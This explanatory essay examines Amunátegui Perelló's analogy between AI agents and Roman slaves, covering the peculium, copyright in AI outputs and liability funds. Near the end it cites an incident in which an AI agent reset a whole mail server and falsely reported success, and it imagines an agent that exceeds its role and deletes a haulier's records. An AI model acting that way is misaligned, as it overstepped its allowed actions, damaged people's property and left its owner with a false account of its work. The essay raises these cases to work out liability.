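# Carlos Amunátegui Perelló on Roman slavery and the peculium as models for artificial intelligence

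## Amunátegui Perelló and the Roman law of slaves who did business

Carlos Amunátegui Perelló is a Chilean professor of Roman and civil law who compares artificial intelligence with the slaves of ancient Rome. He uses the term "artificial agents" to mean AI systems that perform tasks a human could not do without thinking, whether or not they have a robot body. Such a system is legally property, but it produces texts and images, enters into contracts and causes damage, so lawyers have to decide who owns the output and who pays for the damage. Roman jurists dealt with a similar problem for centuries, because slaves were also property yet worked, traded and caused harm. One of their solutions was the peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage as if it were the slave's own, though it legally remained the master's. Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital peculium for robots, an idea Izumo discusses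 in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*.

Amunátegui Perelló is a tenured law professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. He took his doctorate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and has held visiting posts at Osaka and Columbia. His publisher Tirant lo Blanch's author page, *Carlos Amunátegui Perelló*, says he has written seven monographs and more than 150 articles, and helped design the reform that put neurorights (protections for brain activity and the data drawn from it) into the Chilean constitution. Four of his works are relevant to the comparison. *Libertad y esclavitud en Roma arcaica* (2019) is an article on freedom and slavery in early Rome, and *Arcana Technicae* is a short book on law and AI. In a newspaper column, *Consciencia, personalidad e Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), he raises the idea of giving artificial agents a legal status like that of a company,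 or of an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted. Liability for their acts would then fall on a stable patrimony, a set of assets and debts that the law treats as one estate. In the article *Producciones de agentes artificiales* (2021), he argues that what an artificial agent produces belongs to its owner, and likens the agent's status to a slave's. He does not mention the peculium in the two articles or the column.

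*Arcana Technicae* may discuss the peculium, but this account of the book relies on a review by Balmaceda Hoyos (2026) in *Book Review*, not on the book's own text. The publisher dates the book to April 2020, while Balmaceda Hoyos gives 2021 and adds that it has not been translated from Spanish. He reports that Amunátegui Perelló uses Roman-law analogies to work out who is liable for autonomous systems and who owns what they make. He finds this part of the book "particularly engaging" and says that it places AI within the ordinary evolution of law instead of treating it as a break. He does not say which analogies the book uses, and he does not mention slaves or the peculium.

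### Property that could make a contract

In his 2019 article on the origins of the slave's position, Amunátegui Perelló argues that subordinate labour in the region around Rome is older than slavery proper. At the cemetery of Osteria dell'Ossa, graves without goods appear on the edge of a richer group in the eighth century BC, and he reads them as a sign that some people worked for others. Slavery as a formal status probably came in under Etruscan influence. For a long time it existed alongside nexum, a form of debt bondage in which citizens worked for a creditor but kept their citizenship. Slavery became the main source of forced labour only after a statute of 326 BC abolished nexum.

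Amunátegui Perelló observes that the head of a Roman household held the same power, including that of life and death, over his children and his slaves. The children, however, were free, and he thinks the Roman word for liberty, *libertas*, grew out of this contrast. His observation is useful for understanding the law of business because the jurists discuss sons and slaves under the same headings, then separate them on a few points where freedom makes a difference.

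Gaius, a second-century jurist, wrote the *Institutes* as a textbook for students. He lists a slave among tangible things, along with land, clothing, gold and silver (2.13). In a passage that Amunátegui Perelló quotes in a footnote, Gaius says that whatever a slave acquires, the master acquires (1.52). If a slave bought a cart, the master owned it, and if a customer promised the slave 500, the right to sue for it belonged to the master.

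Debts did not pass in the same way. The main evidence is the Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Scott (1932) translated it in *The Digest or Pandects*. "A slave cannot owe anything, nor can anything be due to a slave," writes the jurist Ulpian at 15.1.41. He explains that people who speak of a slave's debts are describing a fact, not an obligation in civil law. A creditor therefore could not sue the slave. A son's creditor was better off. Ulpian says at 15.1.44 that anyone who contracts with a son has two debtors, the son for the full amount and the father up to the value of the peculium.

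A slave's promise did have some legal effect, however. Papinian, at 15.1.50.2, accepts that even a slave incurs a "natural" obligation, which no court would enforce against him but which a third party could guarantee. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, writes that in the law of sale and agency, Roman lawyers likewise thought of slaves sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals.

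Taken alone, these rules would have made slaves nearly useless in trade. The master collected every gain, and a supplier who sold on credit had nobody to sue.

### Five claims against the master

The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice at Rome, gave creditors several kinds of claim against the master. These differed in their conditions and in how much a creditor could recover.

If the master had authorised the deal (*quod iussu*, "on the master's order"), he owed the whole debt. Gaius gives this rule at 4.70, in the translation by Francis de Zulueta that the Ames Foundation reproduces. His reason is that someone who deals with a slave on the master's authority is really giving credit to the master. The Digest has a title on the rule at 15.4.

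**For an appointed manager (*institoria*).** A master who put a slave in charge of a shop or other business likewise owed the whole of any debt arising from that business (Gaius 4.71; Digest 14.3). A twin claim, the *exercitoria*, covered ships (Digest 14.1). Ulpian argues, in a passage Scott also translates, that it is fair for whoever appointed a ship's captain to answer for him, because people have to make bargains with the captain about the needs of the voyage without knowing whether he is slave or free, and often lack the time or the right place to find out. With a shopkeeper there is more time to ask questions, and the master could also limit his liability by putting up a notice. Paul (Digest 15.1.47) imagines a notice forbidding all business with "my slave Januarius", which frees the master from the *institoria* but not from the next claim.

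The *actio de peculio* (Digest 15.1) allowed a creditor to claim a slave's business debts from the master, up to the value of the peculium. The master did not need to have ordered the contract or appointed the slave, and Gaius says the claim was available even if the master had prohibited the contract (15.1.29.1). Ulpian says it was also available to someone who contracted with a slave belonging to an inheritance before the heir had accepted it, when the slave temporarily had no master (15.1.3). This is the *hereditas iacens*, or unaccepted inheritance, that Amunátegui Perelló mentions in his newspaper column.

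The peculium could be large. Ulpian, in Scott's translation of 15.1.7.4, says it can include movable goods, land, claims against outsiders, and other slaves together with their own peculia. It was still the master's property. Pomponius says at 15.1.4 that the peculium is what the master has set aside, whatever the slave's own accounts show, and that the master can increase it, reduce it or take it all back. The praetor set one limit on this power. According to Ulpian at 15.1.21, if the master had removed assets from the peculium in bad faith, the court counted them as though they were still there.

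The order of payment mattered more to creditors. Before valuing the peculium, the court subtracted whatever the slave owed the master. This required a legal fiction, because a slave could not owe anything in civil law and a master could not sue his own slave. Ulpian writes at 15.1.9.2 that the master is presumed to have proceeded against the slave before anyone else. The court also subtracted debts to other members of the household and to people under the master's guardianship. Outside creditors then competed for the remainder, and Gaius explains at 15.1.10 that priority went to the first to obtain judgment, not the first to sue.

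If the peculium was empty, or the slave had died and the time for suing on it had run out, a creditor could still recover for benefit received (*in rem verso*), to the extent that the slave had used the money or goods for the master's affairs. Digest 15.3 gives many borderline cases. Wheat that a slave bought on credit to feed the household counts, even if it burns in the master's granary before anyone eats it. Decorative stucco on the master's house does not count unless the master had agreed to it, though the creditor may remove it if he can do so without damaging the building. A loan that the slave merely said he would spend on the master does not count either, because the lender should have checked.

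Here too, the slave's debts to the master were deducted from what a creditor could recover. In Ulpian's example at 15.3.10.7, a slave who owes his master thirty gold pieces borrows forty from someone else and spends them on the master's business. The lender recovers only ten, because the first thirty settled what the slave already owed.

The last claim, **for a share of the trading stock (*tributoria*)**, is described at Gaius 4.72 and Digest 14.4. It applied where a slave traded with stock belonging to the peculium and the master knew about it. Ulpian says at 14.4.1 that such a master, who could otherwise deduct what the slave owed him before other creditors were paid, has to share as an outside creditor would. The master divided the stock himself, in proportion to what each person was owed, and creditors could bring the claim against him if he cheated.

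Suárez Blázquez, in *El peculio como ente jurídico autónomo y matriz de la "merx peculiaris"*, calls the peculium an autonomous legal business entity. Some of the jurists do talk that way. Papirius Fronto compared the peculium to a man because it is born, grows, shrinks and dies, and Paul says at 15.1.47.6 that it resembles the property of a free person. But a Roman master could withdraw the capital whenever he liked, short of fraud, and under *de peculio* he ranked ahead of the business's suppliers. A company's shareholders do not have that priority and ordinarily cannot withdraw its capital at will. "Autonomous" therefore seems too strong, though the peculium was clearly a separate account with legal consequences.

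### One debt under three of the claims

Suppose a slave runs a cloth business. The peculium is worth 10,000, all of it trading stock. The slave owes the master 2,000 and an outside supplier 12,000, and has no other creditors.

If the supplier sues *de peculio*, the master first deducts the 2,000 he is owed, and the supplier gets the remaining 8,000. If the master knew of the trade and the supplier uses the *tributoria*, the two share the stock in proportion to what each is owed. The debts total 14,000 against assets of 10,000, so the supplier receives 12,000/14,000 of the stock, about 8,571, and the master keeps about 1,429. If the master ordered the purchase, he owes the full 12,000, regardless of the size of the fund.

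| Claim | What brings it into play | Supplier receives | Effect on the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De peculio* | A business debt of the slave | 8,000 | Keeps 2,000 of the fund |
| *Tributoria* | The master knew of the trade with peculium stock | about 8,571 | Keeps about 1,429 of the fund |
| *Quod iussu* | The master's order | 12,000 | Loses the fund and pays 2,000 more |

A debt within the terms of a manager's appointment would also bring in the full 12,000.

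The 8,571 is only slightly more than the 8,000, and it rests on the generous assumption that the whole fund was trading stock. The *tributoria* reached only that stock, while *de peculio* reached everything in the fund. Gaius warns at 4.74a that a slave may well trade with a third or a quarter of the peculium and hold the rest in other things. If a quarter of the fund in the example were stock, the supplier's share under the *tributoria* would fall to about 2,143. The stock would have to be worth more than about 9,333 of the 10,000 before the *tributoria* paid the supplier more than *de peculio*. So the creditor had to know something about the slave's affairs to choose well, and Gaius, at 4.74, thought it foolish to fall back on the peculium if one could prove an order or an appointment.

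The slave, the cloth and the debt are the same in all three cases, and the result rose from 8,000 to 12,000 because of the master's own part in the business. A master who stayed out of it risked only the fund; one who knew that the slave was trading lost his priority over the stock; one who gave the order, or appointed the slave as manager, was liable without limit. Limited liability was therefore one rule among several, and the one under which the owner risked least. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, likewise describe the Roman law of slave-run businesses as a heterogeneous framework. Anyone who borrows only the peculium adopts the limit on liability but leaves out the rules that removed it.

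### When the slave did harm

Different rules applied when a slave committed theft, injury or damage to property. The victim had a noxal action against the master, who could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, which was called noxal surrender. Gaius explains at 4.75 that it would be unfair for the wickedness of slaves to cost their masters more than the slaves' own bodies. The master's liability was therefore limited to the value of the slave, unless he had known of the wrong and could have stopped it. In that case, under Digest 9.4.2 and the texts that follow it, he owed the full sum and could not surrender the slave instead. Liability also followed the slave, so under the rule at Gaius 4.77 a buyer took on the noxal claim, and a slave who gained freedom became personally liable.

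Claims for a slave's wrongdoing did not normally reach the peculium. Ulpian says at Digest 50.17.58 that the courts do not usually grant an action *de peculio* on penal grounds. The edict's wording supports this, since in Scott's translation of 15.1.1.2 it covers "whatever business is transacted" with a person in another's power. A supplier transacts business with the slave and, as Ulpian remarks at 15.1.32, considers the peculium when deciding whether to give credit. A man whose warehouse the slave has burned down has done neither. Nor could anyone claim the slave's own market value through the peculium, because, as Africanus says at 15.1.38.2, nobody is part of his own peculium.

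There were some exceptions. If a slave stole and the master ended up richer, the victim could sue the master *de peculio* for the amount of that gain. Labeo, whom Ulpian cites at 15.1.3.12, thought it most unjust for a master to profit from his slave's theft and not account for it. Shipowners, innkeepers and stable keepers were liable for damage and theft by their staff under special rules. Pérez Simeón, in *The limitation of liability of the shipowner, the innkeeper and the operator*, finds that classical law limited this liability where a slave had gone into the trade on his own initiative, so liability again depended on how far the master was involved.

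Harm could also reduce the peculium indirectly, at the expense of the business creditors. Ulpian says at Digest 15.1.11 that a master who has paid damages in a noxal action may deduct them from the peculium, while one who has surrendered the slave may deduct nothing. Suppose the slave in the cloth merchant example would fetch 5,000. If a court puts the damage at 3,000, the master will probably pay, and the supplier's claim *de peculio* drops from 8,000 to 5,000. If the damage is 7,000, surrender is cheaper. The victim then gets a slave worth 5,000 and bears the rest of the loss, and the supplier can still claim 8,000, though only within a year under Digest 15.2.1.

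## Who owns what an artificial agent produces

A Roman master collected everything his slave gained, though his losses through the slave were often limited. In his 2021 article *Producciones de agentes artificiales*, Amunátegui Perelló takes up the question of gains for AI, asking who owns the pictures, texts and predictions that AI systems produce and whether copyright can cover them under existing Chilean law.

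Amunátegui starts from the division between persons, who hold rights, and things, over which persons hold rights. The German jurist Savigny made this division central to private law in the nineteenth century. Amunátegui classes artificial agents as things because they have none of the attributes of a person. He acknowledges proposals to give them their own legal status, including one from the European Parliament, but he is describing the law in force. He also notes that Rome drew the line less sharply, since *persona* did not mean a holder of rights there and not every human being held rights.

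Whether an agent is a corporeal or incorporeal thing also matters, because Chilean law has different rules for transferring each kind and for acquiring it by long possession. Under article 565 of the Civil Code, corporeal things have a real existence that the senses can perceive, and incorporeal things are mere rights. The division goes back to Gaius, and Amunátegui Perelló admits that it is somewhat incoherent, because some things, apparently including algorithms, are neither perceptible nor rights. He argues that an agent is more than its algorithm, because it combines a program with units that take in data, process it and output results, and that the program becomes perceptible when the agent acts. Since an agent is not a right and the senses can perceive its output, he classifies it as corporeal.

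This step is open to doubt, because someone who reads a forecast perceives the forecast, not the program that calculated it. To support the idea that an agent is a single object, Amunátegui Perelló uses the Roman category of composite things. He takes it from the jurist Pomponius, whose examples are a building, a ship and a cupboard. Pomponius puts a human being in a different class, with beams and stones, as a body that a single spirit holds together, so in this argument the agent corresponds to the ship rather than the slave.

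Under article 643 of the Civil Code, the owner of a thing also owns its fruits, meaning what it produces. Amunátegui Perelló treats a financial prediction as the agent's natural fruit and the price someone pays for it as a civil fruit. Citing articles 781, 790 and 1919, he adds that the right to fruits goes with the enjoyment of the thing, so a lessee takes them in the owner's place, as does a usufructuary, who has a right to use another person's property and keep its yield.

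### What the slave adds

Most of this argument would work as well with a cow as with a slave. The comparison with slaves becomes useful when the argument reaches copyright. Chilean law protects an agent's program by copyright, and Amunátegui Perelló says that the copyright holder also owns the agent's outputs. The Chilean jurist Alejandro Guzmán Brito had written that ideal things, such as literary works, bear no natural fruits. A novel can earn royalties, for example, but it does not produce another novel. Amunátegui Perelló accepts this as the traditional rule but makes an exception for agents, because they generate goods through their own activity. In a footnote, he compares them in this respect to Roman slaves, who did produce fruits through their labour.

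If agents are corporeal things, Guzmán Brito's rule does not apply to them, so the comparison matters most if that classification fails. The comparison also helps with a difficulty in article 644 of the Code, which defines natural fruits as those that nature gives, with or without the help of human industry. It is hard to describe a forecast as something nature gives. Amunátegui could have cited a Roman precedent, Digest 7.7.4, where Gaius says that the fruit of a slave consists in his labour.

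Slaves also acquired things by means other than their labour. When one person owned a slave and another had the usufruct, the jurists had to divide what the slave brought in. Gaius (*Institutes* 2.91) gives the usufructuary whatever the slave acquired by his own work or by means of the usufructuary's property, and gives the owner everything else. Under this rule, the usufructuary takes the wages a slave earns as a weaver, but the owner takes 500 left to the slave in a will. Labeo, whom Ulpian reports at Digest 7.1.21, asked instead for whose sake the testator had made the gift.

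Who owned a slave's purchase depended on whose money paid for it. At 7.1.25.1 Ulpian discusses a slave under usufruct who buys another slave on credit. Ownership of the new slave remains uncertain until someone pays the price, and if the money comes from the usufructuary's funds, he counts as having been the owner all along. Gaius does not include a person who had merely hired the slave among those who acquire through slaves, so the hirer had to rely on his contract.

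The jurists also refused to treat a slave woman's child as fruit, although a calf was the fruit of the cow. The child went to the owner because, as Ulpian explains at Digest 7.1.68, a human being cannot be among the fruits of a human being. That reason does not apply to software, so the exception would not stop a lessee from claiming a second agent that the leased one had written.

Article 643 has no equivalent of Gaius's division, because ordinary things do not buy goods or receive legacies. The 2021 article deals with what an agent produces by its labour, such as pictures and forecasts. If a leased agent bought shares, the fruits argument alone would not be enough to decide who owned them. Under the Roman rule for usufruct, ownership would depend on who had supplied the money.

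### A forecast and a picture

Suppose a software company leases an agent to a mining firm for 1,000 a month. The firm uses it to forecast the price of copper and to draw a picture for the cover of its annual report.

The forecast is a natural fruit and belongs to the mining firm as lessee. If the firm sells it to a bank for 300, the 300 is the firm's civil fruit, while the monthly 1,000 is the software company's. The firm owns the document, but the law of fruits gives it no claim against a rival whose own agent arrives at the same figure.

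Anyone who sees the report can copy the picture, so the firm needs copyright to prevent that. Chile's Law 17.336 on intellectual property protects authors' rights in "works of the intelligence", and Amunátegui Perelló concedes that its definitions of the kinds of author seem meant for natural persons. He finds a possible way round this in article 8, which has had special rules for computer programs since 1990. Its second paragraph gives an employer the copyright in programs that employees write as part of their job. Under the third, if someone commissions a program, the law presumes that the author has assigned the rights to the customer, unless they agree otherwise in writing.

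Amunátegui sets the second paragraph aside because an agent is not an employee. But he argues that a digital picture counts as a program because it can be expressed in source code, and that the phrase "on commission" is broad enough to cover any relationship between an agent and its user. The mining firm commissioned the picture, so the firm would hold the copyright.

It would hold only the economic rights, such as the right to reproduce the picture or license it for a fee. Moral rights, which include the rights to be named as author and to object to alterations, protect something that Amunátegui Perelló considers unique to humans, with no parallel in what a machine creates.

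Amunátegui offers this as a possible reading and still calls the protection doubtful in his conclusion. Parts of the reading are strained. By his own account, Chile modelled its definition of a program on a Spanish statute, which describes a sequence of instructions for making a computer system perform a task, whereas a picture file mostly stores data for display. The third paragraph of article 8 also works by assignment, and an agent has no rights to assign. A Roman slave, by contrast, could acquire property for his master without first owning it himself.

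Other Chilean scholars read the law more strictly. Azuaje Pirela (2020) finds in *Protección jurídica de los productos de la inteligencia artificial* that existing concepts do not allow copyright in works that AI makes autonomously. Amunátegui Perelló calls the article excellent. In *Creación y titularidad sobre activos de propiedad intelectual creados autónomamente*, Jadresic Simonetti (2024) points out that the term of protection depends on the author's death, and concludes that Chile would have to change its rules on authorship before copyright could cover such works.

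Amunátegui Perelló also gives a practical reason for protecting machine-made works. If the law denies them copyright, he warns, people will probably pass them off as their own, which would defeat the purpose of copyright and distort the economy. He thinks this already happens with patents. He quotes the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, who writes that Siemens reported in 2019 that it had been unable to seek protection for several AI-generated inventions. Abbott also writes that patent offices have probably granted patents on such inventions for decades because applicants did not disclose the AI's part. The incentive to lie is plausible, but it is a better argument for amending the law than for interpreting a rule about programs to cover pictures.

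### Machine-made works in 2026

Chile's copyright registry, the Departamento de Derechos Intelectuales, tries to deal with false claims through its form, the *Declaración de persona natural* (2024). Applicants must describe the creative process and any use of generative AI, and state whether the output was random or resulted from their own work. They must also attach the AI platform's licence, which matters to the mining firm because it may have its own terms on outputs. An applicant can still lie, and an owner need not register, because Chilean copyright arises on creation.

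The registry introduced such forms after a dispute in 2023. The artist Nicolás Mladinic had used the image generator Midjourney to make *39,000*, a series of pictures about clothing dumped in the Atacama desert, and the registry refused to protect them. Morales Montes and Ossa Rojas, who heads the registry, report in *Inteligencia artificial y el registro de obras intelectuales* (2026) that the registry offered to register the accompanying text alone and that the applicant declined.

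Mladinic later registered three other pictures. For one, according to Jadresic Simonetti, he had Midjourney describe two earlier images, chose some of the descriptions, added his own words and used the result as a new prompt. He also gave the registry a detailed account of the process. Jadresic Simonetti considers writing that prompt a creative act. Midjourney generated the final image both times, so the difference between refusal and acceptance is small and depends heavily on what the applicant can document. If the mining firm typed one sentence and took the first result, its application would probably fail. A designer who started from her own sketches and kept a record would have a much better chance.

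Morales Montes and Ossa Rojas call an output without significant human intervention a *mero producto*, a "mere product". It falls outside copyright, but people can still trade it, and it has value for whoever possesses the tool or exploits the result. This view is compatible with the fruits argument but not with the reading of article 8. The mining firm can own and sell the picture file without being able to stop others from copying the image. Morales Montes and Ossa Rojas do not choose between the tool's owner and its user, but the ordinary rule that a lessee takes the fruits would answer that question. No Chilean court has settled in a final judgment whether such works can be registered.

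In the United States, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried a route similar to the one through article 8. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture and claimed the rights himself under the rules on commissioned work. The Copyright Office refused, and its review board upheld the refusal in February 2022. As Jadresic Simonetti explains, who owned the rights never mattered, because without a human author there was no protected work. Thaler also lost in court, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

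People who use AI as part of a larger work have had more success claiming copyright. The US Copyright Office accepted Kris Kashtanova as the author of the text and arrangement of the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not of its Midjourney images. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because a human had selected and arranged the AI-generated material, according to Azuaje Pirela's *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor* (2025). The mining firm might therefore be able to protect the design of its cover in the United States, but not the picture on it. Morales Montes and Ossa Rojas, writing in 2026, still describe human authorship as indispensable there.

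Thaler did obtain a patent in South Africa, where the patent office accepted another of his programs, DABUS, as the inventor. He had claimed the patent as DABUS's creator and owner, and Jadresic Simonetti notes that one could understand this as accession, the principle that gives the owner of a thing its fruits.

Since 1988, United Kingdom law has treated the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author. Amunátegui Perelló says his reading of article 8 leads to a similar result. But the British rule does not make clear whether that person is the mining firm, which asked for the picture, or the software company, which supplied the agent. The only case he knows of, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2007), did not settle this. In *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor*, Jadresic Simonetti draws on Osorio Umaña to argue that the British rule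 still requires a relevant human contribution and so protects less than it seems to. He would nevertheless use the test in Chile when the arrangements are themselves creative.

Chile's legislators have not addressed who owns works produced by AI. Azuaje Pirela found no provision on the authorship or ownership of such works in the country's AI bill as it stood in late 2025. A Senate committee approved the bill in general in November 2026 and set a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*; the government had not yet filed its promised substitute text. A copyright dispute held up a separate omnibus bill in July, but it concerned training material rather than output. Espinoza (2026), in *¿Es la IA una amenaza para la autoría artística?*, describes a clause that would allow developers to train models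 on protected works.

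## Who pays when an artificial agent contracts or causes harm

The rules on fruits determine who takes an agent's gains, but not who pays its debts. In his September 2020 newspaper column, Amunátegui asks what effect a contract has when a being without a will makes it, and who answers for the acts of a being that cannot be at fault. He also asks who is responsible when an algorithm discriminates arbitrarily.

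Amunátegui Perelló thinks lawyers can address these questions without first defining intelligence. He cites a Roman maxim that every definition is dangerous (Digest 50.17.202), and says that where definitions are uncertain, lawyers should start from cases and extend what the legal system already contains. He raises the possibility of one such extension, a stable patrimony for artificial agents under a status like that of a company or a *hereditas iacens*, which would not include fundamental rights.

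Amunátegui does not choose between the two models, although they are quite different. A company has its own assets, people who run it and an indefinite life. An unaccepted inheritance is only temporary, and in Chile a court can appoint a curator to look after it. Amunátegui also does not say who would put money into the patrimony, how much, or whether the owner would still be liable once it ran out. A creditor would care more about those points than about the model. The second chapter of *Arcana Technicae* covers the personality of algorithms, contracts and tort, but Balmaceda Hoyos's review does not include the book's conclusions about them.

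Amunátegui Perelló's question about contracts is easy to answer when people have made an agreement beforehand. In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (Society for Computers and Law, 2008), the technology lawyer Andrew Katz gives the example of a pension fund and a bank that agree that an investment manager's messages will trigger currency trades. A computer could send those messages just as well, because the will that matters is in the agreement. The question is harder when an agent deals with strangers. If a programming error makes the agent overpay wildly, Katz asks, can the seller insist on the price, or should the seller have realised that the agent was exceeding its authority?

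Roman law is less helpful when an agent causes harm without fault. Heine and Quintavalla point out that a master was liable for a slave's wrong only if someone could prove that the slave was at fault. For AI, they suggest looking for "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour", though an agent can behave unpredictably without making a mistake.

### Property, fund or person

A legislator could leave the agent as ordinary property, like a van, with no assets of its own. Creditors would then claim against the owner, and if a court found the owner liable, they could collect from everything the owner has.

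A fund without legal personality works like the peculium. The owner keeps the money and remains the defendant, but the agent's business creditors can claim only up to the value of the fund.

With full legal personality, the agent itself would own the money and owe the debts, as a company does. It would need people to represent it in court. Its former owner would be roughly like a shareholder, and could no longer take the capital back at will.

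Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, argues that lawyers tend to confuse separate funds with separate persons. The law can set assets aside for a purpose without creating a new legal person to own them, and he thinks the European Parliament missed this when it proposed an "electronic personality" for robots in 2017. If Avila Negri is right, Amunátegui's stable patrimony would not require a company-like status.

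### Proposals for a digital peculium

Katz proposed a fund of this kind in 2008 for software that trades online. He wondered how anyone dealing with a Roman slave knew the size of the peculium or what claims already existed against it, and what stopped the master from taking it back. His scheme relies on a register that would show who owned the agent, how large its fund was and what liabilities it had already taken on. It would be built on the systems that computers already use to verify one another's identity.

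Each contract would state the most the agent could owe under it, and the register would earmark that amount. If an agent had 10,000 euros and 4,000 were earmarked, the next seller would know that 6,000 remained. The earmark would disappear once both sides reported they were satisfied or the time for suing had run out. Katz considers this the most problematic part, because the register would have to change with every transaction.

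An insurer or other financial institution would back the fund. It would probably ask for a full deposit at first, then accept an annual fee in place of part of the deposit as the agent's risks became clearer. Owners who registered would have limited liability, except in cases of fraud or when dangerous goods killed or injured someone. Owners who did not register would be strictly liable for whatever the agent did.

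Pagallo's digital peculium covers robots and other AI applications; Heine and Quintavalla cite his book *The Laws of Robots* (2013) for the idea. Izumo (2018) adds that a robot can have a fund without being a person, so the law could supervise robots while personhood is still premature, and could reuse the Roman rules that supported masters and creditors. Izumo calls the digital peculium a "chrysalis" institution, for the period before robots become truly autonomous, and compares the Roman rules with possible regulations for an autonomous taxi. A taxi is a harder test than trading software because it not only makes contracts with passengers but can also run over people who have no contract with it.

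Heine and Quintavalla borrow from the other Roman claims too. They would hold owners liable for the tasks an agent is supposed to perform, and the producer or programmer liable when it does something else. When a person and an AI work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them went wrong, they would use the claim for benefit received, so that whoever profited from the work pays. If the pricing agents of several companies collude, a court would create a pool and divide it among the victims, an idea they take from the *tributoria*. The Roman claim was very different, since it divided a slave's trading stock among his creditors. For damage outside contracts, they suggest liability insurance alongside the fund.

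They also think that limited liability may suit the early years of a technology, when owners need freedom to experiment, and that more elaborate rules can come later. Historians disagree about whether the praetors introduced the limited claims before or after the unlimited ones, so Roman history is weak evidence for either order.

The most recent of these proposals, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It describes the digital peculium as something like an escrow account, with registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent may cause. They propose this for agents with a known owner, but they worry more about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They would then let courts proceed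 against the agent itself, as maritime courts can arrest a ship and sell it when its owner is out of reach.

The dead owner's heirs would usually own the agent in law, so the practical problem is more often finding the owner than not having one. The example still resembles the *hereditas iacens*, in which creditors could use the claim *de peculio* without the slave becoming a person.

### An unwanted booking and a deleted database

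Suppose a furniture maker gives an AI purchasing agent a fund of 10,000 euros to buy packaging. The agent instead books storage for 12,000 euros, which the firm never uses. While trying to cancel the booking, the agent deletes a haulier's order records and causes 100,000 euros of damage. *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma* (Ramos-Zaga, 2026) describes a similar but smaller real incident, in which an agent that had no tool for deleting a single email reset its owner's whole mail server and reported success.

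If the agent is ordinary property, and the law makes the firm liable for both the booking and the damage, the firm owes 112,000 euros. The storage company and the haulier lose nothing unless the firm is insolvent. But the firm could contest the booking by arguing that the storage company should have noticed that a packaging agent was exceeding its role. Where liability for the damage depends on fault, the firm could also argue that it had taken reasonable care. If both arguments succeed, the storage company and the haulier bear the whole loss.

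Under the Roman rules for a peculium, the storage company recovers 10,000 and loses 2,000. If the agent had instead bought packaging for 12,000, the seller would have recovered the full amount. The firm appointed the agent to buy packaging, and a master was liable without limit for the business he appointed a manager to do. The jurist Paul defines a manager as someone appointed to buy or sell, which fits a purchasing agent well. The limit would therefore seldom matter as long as such an agent kept to its appointed business.

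The haulier has no claim on the fund, since *de peculio* did not normally cover wrongs. The furniture maker could pay the 100,000 or surrender the agent, and would surely choose to surrender it. When a Roman master surrendered a slave, he lost a worker and the victim gained one to keep or sell. The furniture maker can hand over a copy of the program and go on using its own, while the haulier gets the software that deleted its records, which it could probably have licensed for a monthly fee. Surrender would be worth more if the furniture maker had to delete every other copy and transfer the copyright, but nobody could easily check the deletion, and a firm that only rents its agent has no copyright to transfer. Katz speculates that someone harmed by a robot might have the right to take it. That makes more sense, because the owner loses the machine and the victim can sell it.

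A modern statute could open the fund to the haulier as well. If the creditors share the 10,000 in proportion to their claims, the storage company receives about 1,071 and the haulier about 8,929. Making the agent a legal person with the same capital gives the same result.

| Device | Storage company receives | Haulier receives | Furniture maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property, with the firm liable and solvent | 12,000 | 100,000 | 112,000 |
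| Roman peculium, with surrender of the agent | 10,000 | A copy of the program | 10,000 |
| Fund open to both creditors | about 1,071 | about 8,929 | 10,000 |
| Legal person with the same capital | about 1,071 | about 8,929 | 10,000 |

If the firm told the agent to book the storage, the firm's liability depends on whether the agent has legal personality. Under the Roman rules, the order makes the firm liable for the full price. But a shareholder who approves a company's contract ordinarily owes nothing under it.

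### Small funds, copies and shielded owners

Unless the firm is liable with all its assets, the two creditors in this example lose 102,000 euros between them. An owner who can choose the size of the fund has a strong incentive to keep it small, and agents can make very expensive mistakes. Ramos-Zaga mentions an agent that traded cryptocurrency and sent more than 400,000 dollars to a stranger on a social network.

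Ramos-Zaga would make both a fund and insurance compulsory. The operator's contribution would depend on what the agent could access and how many outsiders it dealt with. A human representative would manage the money and handle claims. The requirement would apply only to agents that can alter their owner's or other people's assets without human intervention, so a supervised customer-service chatbot would not need a fund.

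Suppose the furniture maker's insurance covers 80,000 euros, and the deletion counts as part of the agent's job, as the scheme requires. The haulier gets 10,000 from the fund and 80,000 from the insurer. The supplier of the AI model and the furniture maker share the remaining 10,000 according to how far each contributed to the damage, but the supplier is liable only for poor documentation or unusual vulnerability, and the furniture maker only for leaving out available safeguards. If neither did anything wrong, the haulier apparently bears the last 10,000.

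These requirements matter much less to the storage company. It could have checked a register like the one Katz proposes, seen that only 10,000 backed a booking for 12,000, and asked the furniture maker for a guarantee. The haulier never agreed to deal with the agent and had no reason to check. Avila Negri makes the same point about limited companies, where a bank can renegotiate its risk but people harmed by a mine cannot. A limit on liability is therefore much easier to defend for contracts than for damage to outsiders.

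Unlike a Roman slave, an artificial agent can be copied, so an owner whose agent is in debt could abandon it, along with its empty fund, and start an identical one with a clean record. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which carries on a failed business without its liabilities. They suggest a register of who created each agent, and limits on new agents from operators already under sanction. Companies that supply the models could refuse to serve unregistered agents, although this would not stop someone who runs a downloaded model privately. Where the owner is known, it would be simpler to attach the debt to the owner, for instance by treating all of a firm's agents as sharing a single fund.

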